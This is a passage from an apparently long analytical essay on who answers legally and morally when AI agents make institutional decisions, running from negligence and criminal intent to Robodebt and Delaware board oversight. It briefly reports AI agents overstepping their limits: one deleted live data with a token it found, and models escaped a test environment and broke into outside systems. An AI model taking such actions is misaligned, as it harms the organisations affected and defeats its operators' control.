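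The company could still be at fault. Somebody had left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform didn't ask for confirmation. A rental business that lost its bookings could argue that this was careless, whatever the agent's instructions said. Ferguson's comparison with tools oversimplifies what agents do, but it correctly suggests looking for fault in the people who gave the agent its access.

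Ferguson's position is also narrower than the headlines about it. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to generate fake reviews. He thought the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer meant to use it illegally. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. As Brinsa notes, the Austin remarks are an enforcer's stated view and are not backed by a rule or court decision.

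A court may soon have to rule on part of this question. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because the case concerns a developer's care over its own models, it may not settle what duties a business has when it uses someone else's model to do its work.

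### Offences that need a state of mind

The claim that responsibility stays with the institution is weakest in criminal law. Many offences require that someone intended an act or knew a fact. A company has no mind, so courts normally treat the state of mind of a person who works for it as the company's own. If software did the work and no employee knew about it, there may be no state of mind to attribute to the company.

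Break-ins by AI models in 2026 made this a practical problem. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face with no direct human instruction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). But the Act applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that neither the civil nor the criminal hacking laws are well equipped for AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's act that would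 be a crime if a person did it (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Weil's warning applies to an agent that chooses an illegal method by itself. An employee who tells an agent to break into a rival's network has the required intent and is using the agent as a tool. The case is harder when a manager asks only for a result and the agent achieves it by an illegal method that nobody at the company considered.

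When software performs an act, courts can look to its programmer for the relevant state of mind. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program, found no such knowledge and upheld the contracts. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the programmer of an AI agent that devises its own methods may never have thought about the act in question.

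A legislature could respond by presuming intent, treating the company as having whatever intention a person would have needed to do the same thing. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by an AI agent contains presumptions of knowledge and intent. Under such a presumption, a company would gain nothing by removing the people whose minds a prosecutor could examine. But a conviction expresses blame, and a presumption could convict a company that had taken every sensible precaution. Letting the company rebut the presumption would help, but it would also bring back the argument about what the company knew.

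Legislatures can also write offences that don't depend on intent. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. If failing to prevent an AI agent's break-in were a similar offence, a court would examine the company's precautions, for which there is evidence, rather than a state of mind that may never have existed. The US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed something close to this in civil law. Their bill, Stanciuc reports, would make a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack. For most corporate wrongdoing by software, this approach seems better than presuming intent, because it punishes a real failure.

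### Software that makes fewer mistakes than people

Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person or business would have done. That comparison becomes awkward if the software makes fewer errors than the people it replaced. Suppose the insurer's human handlers got one decision in 50 wrong and its agents get one in 1,000 wrong. At 200,000 decisions a day, errors fall from 4,000 to 200. It is hard to call the insurer careless for switching, but 200 people a day still suffer from its errors.

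But the low error rate is not a complete defense to a negligence claim. Courts also ask whether the defendant passed up a precaution that was cheap compared with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose the agents refuse 20,000 claims a day, and a second, separately built agent could check each refusal for ten cents, or $2,000 a day in total. If the check caught 100 wrongful refusals a day worth $5,000 each, customers would receive $500,000 a day that they were owed. An insurer that skipped the check would look careless, even if people used to do the job much worse than the agents do.

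The standard of care can rise as software improves. Claimants will still struggle when no precaution would have prevented the harm, or when only the defendant has the data that would reveal one. A stranger injured by a rare and inexplicable software error may therefore be unable to recover damages from anyone. If a human employee had made the same error, a court might have found the employee careless and the employer liable.

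### Does the law reward an operator for controlling less?

If liability depends on control, an operator can reduce its liability by controlling less. Employment law already works a little like this. A business that directs how its workers do their jobs is usually their employer and liable for their carelessness, while a business that hires independent contractors and lets them choose their methods usually isn't liable for theirs. Companies that license their brand to local owners face a similar choice, because the more closely they manage a local owner's daily operations, the more likely a court is to hold them liable for accidents there.

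Suppose two insurers use the same software. One reviews a sample of refusals every week, discovers in March that its agents are misreading a flood exclusion, and fixes the fault in May. The other has the same fault but reviews nothing and never finds out. The first insurer treated its customers better, but its records prove that it knew about the fault for two months. If penalties depend on knowledge, it may pay more than the second.

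There is little evidence yet of how operators of AI agents respond to these incentives. A careful operator will also have fewer accidents, which may save it more than ignorance would. Still, the worry is serious for automated institutions because they can so easily watch less. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, and an institution could make that choice to limit its legal liability.

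Negligence law partly addresses operators who avoid finding out what their software does, because failing to look can itself be careless. The "had reason to know" standard in Ferguson's Rytr dissent covers some of these operators. Brinsa makes the same point about agents generally, noting that somebody selected the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided whether to record its actions. A court can judge each of the decisions by which an operator gave up control.

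A claim is hard to prove when the operator did not monitor its software and so has no records for the claimant to use. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been but produced no evidence, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. Courts could make the same assumption about an operator that kept no logs, which would make ignorance a weaker defence. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan thinks this insistence already creates an informal federal standard, under which companies need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

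Strict liability more completely removes the reward for avoiding control. American law already applies it to some defective products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. An operator who must pay for harm whether or not it was in control has no legal reason to avoid control and a good financial reason to use it to prevent accidents. Strict liability would also help people injured by software that performs better than human staff, and people would no longer be worse off because a program injured them rather than an employee.

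The objections are mostly about scope and cost. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could deter businesses from using agents at all unless they have ways to manage and insure the risk. That could do harm if the human staff they use instead make more mistakes. Legislators would also have to decide who pays. According to Stanciuc, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. But the business that deployed the agent may have been better able to prevent the harm. Liability rules also don't help if the company responsible can't afford to pay.

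On balance, strict liability suits physical injury, data loss and similar harm to outsiders, who never chose to deal with an agent and can't see how it works. It is less suitable as a rule for all of an agent's disappointing decisions, since many of them breach no duty. The law already gives customers with a contract something close to strict liability.

### The flooded kitchen, rule by rule

The customer's refused claim falls under several of these rules at once, and automation affects each of them differently.

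| Legal route | What the customer or regulator must show | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under the policy | A valid claim and no payment by the deadline | Almost none |
| Negligence, where courts allow it alongside the contract | A reasonable precaution that the insurer failed to take | Harder if errors are rare, easier if logs reveal a pattern |
| Refusal in bad faith, in some US states | That the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis to refuse, or recklessly ignored this | Much harder if no person read the file |
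| Penalty for unfair claims practices, in many US states | Conscious disregard of the rules, or frequent violations | Easier through frequency, because the same error repeats |

She should win on the policy. The insurer owes her the repair costs and probably interest, and blaming the agent or its supplier doesn't help the insurer. If the supplier was at fault, the insurer can pursue it under their contract, but the customer doesn't have to wait for the outcome. In California, AB 316 would also bar the insurer from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously, though that defense would fail anyway in a dispute over an unpaid claim.

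Automation may save the insurer money in bad-faith lawsuits. In some states a customer can recover much more than the value of her claim if the insurer knew it had no good reason to refuse. She would have that case if a human handler saw that the exclusion didn't apply and refused anyway. If an AI agent refused, she might find that nobody at the insurer knew about her claim until she complained. But once she has written to point out that the agent misread the exclusion, an insurer that lets its agents repeat the refusal without a person reading her complaint is arguably reckless.

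The rule in the last row doesn't require finding anyone with a guilty mind. A model law that many US states follow lets insurance regulators act when violations are frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. One handler's misreading affects only that handler's files, but a fault that every agent shares may affect thousands of customers in a week. A regulator with access to the insurer's records could count them.

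## Which human being answers when no human took the decision?

A regulator that counted the insurer's wrongful refusals could fine the insurer without finding anyone who had done wrong. Sometimes there is no such person. The insurer owes the customer her money either way, so this matters more to someone who wants an explanation or wants the fault fixed. Institutions often respond by naming a person to answer for the software, which works only if that person has real power over it.

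### Matthias's responsibility gap

The customer with the flooded kitchen might still ask whose fault the refusal was. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine that learns makes a decision, the outcome may be nobody's fault.

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee what it would do.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, predict it.
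3. Therefore neither the maker nor the operator deserves blame for what it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

His argument goes too far in covering legal liability as well as moral blame. The insurer owes the customer her money under the policy whether or not anyone could have predicted the refusal.

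The second premise is also too strong. Most current AI agents run on models that don't change while in use. Nobody can predict everything these agents will do, but an insurer that has measured its agents' error rate can foresee about 200 wrong decisions a day, even if it can't tell which customers will suffer. Its managers also decide what the agents may do without a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents a more plausible version of Matthias's claim, in which the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

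Some of the gap remains despite these objections. Suppose the managers tested the agents properly, checked a sample of refusals and fixed every fault they found, and wrongly refusing the customer was one of the few errors left. A human handler who misread her policy would probably deserve a little blame, but nobody deserves blame for the agent's error. Matthias was right that replacing people with software can remove blame, even if he overstated how often it happens.

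### Replies to Matthias

Large organisations had a similar problem long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to find one who deserves blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI responsibility gap reduces to this problem and to the question of whether groups can act as agents. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the debate to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility.

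The problem is probably old, but automation changes which people shape a decision and can make the problem worse. The insurer has only ten staff. Most of the other people who shaped the refusal work for the company that trained the model or the one that built the claims software. The customer can't easily question them, and the insurance regulator may have no power over them.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Nyholm and Lang, writing with a co-author about opaque medical AI, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things that aren't strictly their fault. Dog owners do something like this when they apologise and pay for a neighbour's torn coat, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The insurer's head of claims could likewise promise to answer for the agents' refusals and correct the wrong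 ones. But an employee who accepts that role because the job requires it, and who has no power to change how the agents work, can't keep that promise.

The most useful reply for an automated institution is that a person can be accountable, in Bovens's sense, without being to blame. Even if the head of claims did nothing wrong, she can explain how the agents came to misread the exclusion and what the insurer has done for the other customers affected. This gives the customer and the regulator someone to question without blaming her for a mistake she did not make. She does deserve blame if she refuses to explain, or if she leaves the fault in place once she knows about it.

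### Four gaps instead of one

These replies address different worries, which is easier to see using the division Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They think Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability and that AI can open three other gaps.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Every manager took proper care, but the agent still refused a valid claim |
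| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their conduct to the people it affects | The employee who answers the phone can't tell the customer why the agent refused |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens or a public forum | A benefits agency can't tell a parliamentary committee how its software calculates debts |
| Active responsibility | Someone who recognises a duty to prevent harm and is able and willing to carry it out | Nobody at the insurer thinks that checking the flood exclusion is their job |

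A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. If the insurer set up a fund that automatically paid every wronged customer, few customers would care that no one could be blamed, but the employee on the phone still couldn't explain the refusal. The gap in active responsibility is arguably the most important for an automated institution, because it exists before anyone is harmed and the institution can close it by giving someone the job of preventing harm.

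Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "fatalism", which treats the gap as new and unsolvable, and "deflationism", which dismisses it as a false problem. They also criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new law or technical tool will be enough. They propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", so that the software and the organisation around it respond to the relevant human reasons and fit what people are able to do. Any refusal of a claim by the agents would have to rest on reasons that the policy supports, and somebody would have to understand the agents well enough to notice when it didn't, but a person wouldn't have to approve every refusal.

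### Can the company itself deserve blame?

Perhaps the insurer itself is to blame, rather than any employee. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. A company could then deserve blame for a harm even if its employees together deserve little. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) compares companies with AI systems, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals, and tentatively argues that AI systems might also be responsible agents under certain conditions.

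List doesn't rely on that happening soon. According to Da Silva's *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), List would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or somebody has agreed to take on liability for it. Da Silva thinks moral design is too technically demanding and that an AI's quality can be checked in other ways. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only because independent rules for holding groups responsible already justify them, so AI needs no special agreements. The flooded kitchen example supports Da Silva, since the insurer is liable under its policy without any further agreement. An agreement would be more useful to an injured stranger who couldn't prove negligence.

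Blaming a company becomes stranger the fewer people it has. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* notes that people may resent or denounce a corporation as well as demand money from it. But companies have so far responded to criticism through their people, such as a director who is ashamed of what happened or an employee who objects to doing it again. If a company had no people, it could understand the criticism only if its software did. The insurer still has ten staff and a board, so blaming it makes sense, but Personless Corporation would be a much harder case.

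### The moral crumple zone

An institution that worries about having nobody to blame may end up blaming the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

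Naughton's *Moral crumple zones* lists people in this position, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against driver complacency. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while its computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

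The driver did do something wrong, which is partly why crumple zones are hard to recognise. Someone watching a machine that nearly always works will eventually stop paying attention. That lapse is easy to prove after an accident, but the decisions that made it likely were spread across a company over several years.

Elish's idea implies a test for anyone an institution names as responsible for its software. That person needs the authority to change or stop the software, enough information to tell when it is going wrong, time to act, and the staff or money to repair the damage.

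Suppose the insurer appoints a head of automated claims. If she needs the supplier's permission to pause an agent, she lacks authority. If her monthly report gives the number of refusals but not how many were wrong, she lacks information. If a fault can reach thousands of customers between reports, she lacks time. And if she finds the fault early but has nobody to reopen the old claims, she lacks staff. If she lacks any one of these, it is unfair to blame her for what she couldn't do as a result. But it would be fair to blame her if she had turned down better reports because she preferred not to know.

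The same test applies to the human that Argentina's proposals would require for AI-run companies and to company directors, whatever the law says about their duties.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly a public body can fail to answer for automated decisions, even when the software is simple. The program compared two sets of income records, did a division and sent letters, all without using AI.

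The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits that it had supposedly overpaid. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held income figures for longer periods. Before Robodebt, staff investigated when the two sources didn't match, and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work. The department told people to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, says that the recovery went back to the 2010–11 financial year. The early letters didn't give the number of the department's helpline for these cases. The department had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and at its peak Robodebt started about that many every week.

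If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the program estimated their income by averaging. It divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, Information Age explains. If that estimate differed from what they had reported, the program could raise a debt automatically.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would seem to owe A$500 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total, although she owed nothing.

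Such cases were common. The Conversation reports that 75% of those affected received Newstart or Youth Allowance, the main payments for unemployed and young people. Only 20% to 40% of people on those payments had any earnings while receiving them. So for most of the others who had worked during the year, averaging would assign wages to fortnights when they had earned nothing.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, perhaps because some notices didn't depend on averaging. Some people borrowed money or drew on their pensions to pay. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving notices gave evidence to the later inquiry, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels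 systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind didn't comply with the law. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department kept averaging other people's incomes and didn't appeal the rulings. An appeal would have risked a published decision against it.

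The Robodebt Royal Commission, an inquiry of Australia's most powerful kind, reported in July 2023. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Prime Minister Albanese's statement in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard.

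The government cancelled or repaid the debts. It also agreed to A$112 million in compensation in a class action settlement that a court approved in 2021, and to another A$475 million in 2025. Individuals faced much lighter consequences. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of the department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

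Robodebt doesn't fit Matthias's argument, because anyone with a payslip could have worked out by hand what the program would do. Officials had both control and foresight, so some of them deserved blame. Yet for four years no official would explain to the public why averaging was lawful, and hardly anyone inside the scheme treated that question as their job. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the scheme had gaps in public accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. An institution can avoid answering for even a simple program's decisions, so making AI easier to explain wouldn't by itself prevent another Robodebt.

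### The UK's Senior Managers regime

British financial regulation is meant to settle in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis. According to the Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026), it ensures that firms identify their senior decision-makers and that these people are clear about their responsibilities. Regulators approve the most senior managers individually, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the insurer were British, one of these statements would probably cover its claims operation.

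The regulator can find a manager guilty over a firm's breach of a rule only if it shows that the firm broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these include steps to stop a breach from continuing as well as steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that idea before the regime started.

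A case about ordinary software shows how the test works. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620, because he had accepted the main supplier's assurances too easily and hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. He was fined even though he hadn't written the faulty software. A head of claims who took a supplier's word that its agents could read a flood exclusion would be in a similar position. Blaming the head of IT probably wouldn't help her, since the claims were her responsibility.

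In principle, this addresses the crumple zone problem well, because the regulator judges managers on what they did with the power they had. The regime also allows for cases in which no individual is culpable. If the head of claims took every reasonable step and the agents still refused valid claims, the insurer would pay and she would not be punished, though she would still have to explain what happened.

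### Reasonable steps when agents do the work

Nobody has said clearly what the reasonable steps are when agents do most of the work. A January 2026 report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee quoted David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, as saying that individuals were "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, complained that managers were already accountable for something the regulator hadn't finished explaining.

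Some firms object to the principle itself. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the argument that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome, and that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to understand it. The FCA seems right, provided that understanding means something a manager can achieve. The head of claims can't trace how a model arrived at a sentence, but she can find out how often the agents are wrong, which customers they fail and how quickly she could stop them. If she can't find out these things, the insurer shouldn't have let the agents refuse claims.

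In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. The review expects firms and consumers to delegate more decisions to AI, which will start transactions as well as recommend them. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the review found that the regulatory framework remains sound but is under strain. In Aveni's account of the review, which uses the same five roles as Feng and colleagues, the framework works well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, but evidence of meaningful human control becomes hard to produce once they only approve or observe. The insurer's staff, who see only the exceptions, are already at about that point.

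No firm told the review that the accountability model should change, and the review recommended clearer guidance on reasonable steps. The law firm CMS still described how the reasonable steps test applies as an open question (*The Mills Review*). Separate reforms to the regime in 2026 added general FCA guidance on reasonable steps and on escalating problems, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

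The FCA answered the committee on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' trials. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. But in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the firm, argued that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

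A month later the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the message as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

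A manager who answers for the agents' decisions also needs to know how much checking is enough. Vague guidance has some advantages, since a fixed list of checks would soon be out of date and firms might do only what was on it. But it risks leaving the first real standard to an enforcement case, in which a regulator who already knows about the fault decides what the manager should have noticed. Managers can partly protect themselves by recording what they knew and why they set each limit on the agents.

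The regulator's own use of AI may complicate this further. The Mills Review's central recommendation is that the FCA use AI in supervision and eventually let its agents sort firms' submissions and test the evidence in them. If the insurer's agents also wrote those submissions, software could both write and assess the explanation for a refused claim. The head of claims would still be responsible for what the insurer told the regulator, so she would need to read it before it went out.

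## What must directors do when they cannot watch the work?

The head of claims answers to a board whose members may meet four times a year and never open a claim file. They couldn't read 200,000 decisions a day, and company law doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to make sure that serious problems reach them and must not knowingly ignore the ones that do, but they can meet that duty even if the company wrongs many customers.

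### What a board can hand over

If the insurer is a Delaware corporation, section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires its board to manage the business or direct those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Others can therefore do all of the daily work, and the section doesn't require them to be human. Each director, however, must be a natural person, and only directors can sit on the committees that exercise the board's powers.

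The rules on officers refer to a "person" rather than a "natural person". But a program isn't a legal person of any kind, so an AI agent with the title of chief executive, like Seymour Cash at Anthropic's shop, probably isn't legally an officer.

Chancellor Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) lists decisions that belong to the board itself: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Paying or refusing a claim is ordinary business, which the board can leave to agents. But replacing almost the whole claims department with software is arguably a fundamental change, and the directors would be wise to know about it beforehand.

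Once directors have approved the change, the business judgement rule protects them. Courts presume that they acted in good faith and don't ask whether they chose well. Allen wrote that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" creates no liability if the directors reached it through a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. A shareholder who sues because they think the agents were a mistake will therefore lose if the directors looked into matters such as error rates before agreeing. The rule doesn't protect a decision to break the law. If the directors had the agents refuse valid claims because few customers complain, they would be acting in bad faith, even if the policy were profitable.

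### The duty to hear bad news

Directors face a different kind of claim over things they never decided. Caremark was a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. In 1994 prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders quickly brought a derivative suit, claiming that the directors should have known what the staff were doing. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million.

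In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had ruled in Graham that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage". Allen read that narrowly. He said directors may assume that employees are honest, but must also try to make sure the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information, including about whether it is obeying the law. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgement. Caremark's board appeared to have made a good-faith attempt, so Allen thought the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement made up mostly of promises about compliance.

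Ten years later, Justice Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) settled the test. Directors breach their duty of oversight in either of two ways:

1. They utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so don't learn of problems that need their attention.

In both cases the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Holland classed the breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A Delaware company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

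The directors in that case won, even though their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. AmSouth had an officer in charge of such reports, a 19-person compliance department, yearly presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by a committee. The insurer has only ten staff, so it can't copy that arrangement.

Such claims almost always failed until Chief Justice Strine ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that one could proceed. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the company had ten positive tests for the bacteria in 2014, but that year's board minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors pointed to safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. Strine replied that these showed what managers did, not that the board had its own system for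 monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. The insurer would fail in the same way if its agents kept perfect logs but no rule required anyone to tell the board what was in them.

*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) is closer to the insurer's position because it involved software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, and it acted on readings from a faulty sensor. Boeing's analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise the problem and respond. The court saw no evidence that managers told the board about this danger before the first crash.

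Boeing's board had no regular process for hearing about aircraft safety and relied on what the chief executive chose to send. After the first crash, he told the directors the aircraft was safe. They didn't hear from the heads of engineering and safety until April 2019, a month after the second crash. The court allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of oversight claim.

The rulings in Marchand and Boeing came before any trial, at a stage when the court assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true. Cases that survive this stage usually settle. Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers was perhaps the first of its kind involving a public company's director to reach trial, in July 2025, and it settled on the second day.

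### When software replaces an officer

Officers also owe a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Laster established this in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about a head of human resources who allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment and committed it himself. An officer must try to gather the information needed to run his or her own area, and must deal with red flags in that area or report them to the chief executive or the board. An officer may also have to report a particularly serious red flag in someone else's area.

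A board that can't watch the work therefore depends on a chain of people who each have a legal duty to pass on bad news. If the insurer replaced its head of claims with an agent, it could instruct the agent to report serious faults, but the agent couldn't owe a legal duty to do so or pay damages for failing to. Human officers also hide things, as in the Boeing case, and an agent with no bonus or reputation to protect might report some faults more readily. But if it ran on the same model as the claims agents, it could misread the flood exclusion in the same way and find nothing to report.

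Replacing the officer could also weaken the directors' legal protection. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An AI agent is none of these, although a court might treat its output as a company record. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen consider a milder version of the problem, whether boards can rely on management reports prepared with AI. They trace the right to rely on reports to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management. On that reasoning, the insurer's directors would be much safer relying on a report that the head of claims had checked and signed than on one the agents sent them directly.

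### How bad a failure must be

Boeing shareholders sued again after a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never replaced them. On 13 August 2026 Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the earlier Boeing case proceed, dismissed the new one. By then the board had two committees overseeing safety and compliance and discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders had drawn on the resulting reports for 95 pages of alleged red flags.

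*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, sets out when a warning now counts against directors. They must have seen it, and it must have been so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to what caused the harm, not a routine business risk. In 2022 and 2023, Boeing's board heard about a years-long failure to certify manufacturing steps properly. That wasn't enough, because managers were working on the problem, though they had made little progress.

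This standard is very forgiving, but there is a good argument for it. If shareholders could turn every report of a fault into evidence of disloyalty, directors would ask for fewer reports. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm defended Boeing, says Zurn accepted the company's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A rule that doesn't punish directors for asking questions is valuable in an automated institution, where they can so easily choose to watch less.

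Delaware courts are stricter with directors who learn that the company is breaking the law and delay stopping it. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the directors took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they considered how to replace the income. Chancellor McCormick found that this delay could support a claim of bad faith. Suppose the insurer's board learns in March that the agents are misreading the flood exclusion, and the fault lasts until May. The directors are probably safe if engineers spent those two months testing a correction, but not if the board waited so that the savings would improve the half-year results.

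Courts still allow claims against less attentive boards to proceed. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes an example from September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes another from January 2026.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026. They expect internal monitoring to be complicated because nobody may be able to tell why a model behaved as it did. That is less of an obstacle for a board than for an engineer, because the insurer's directors can learn that a model wrongly refused 50 flood claims yesterday without knowing how it arrived at those refusals.

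### A reporting system for the insurer

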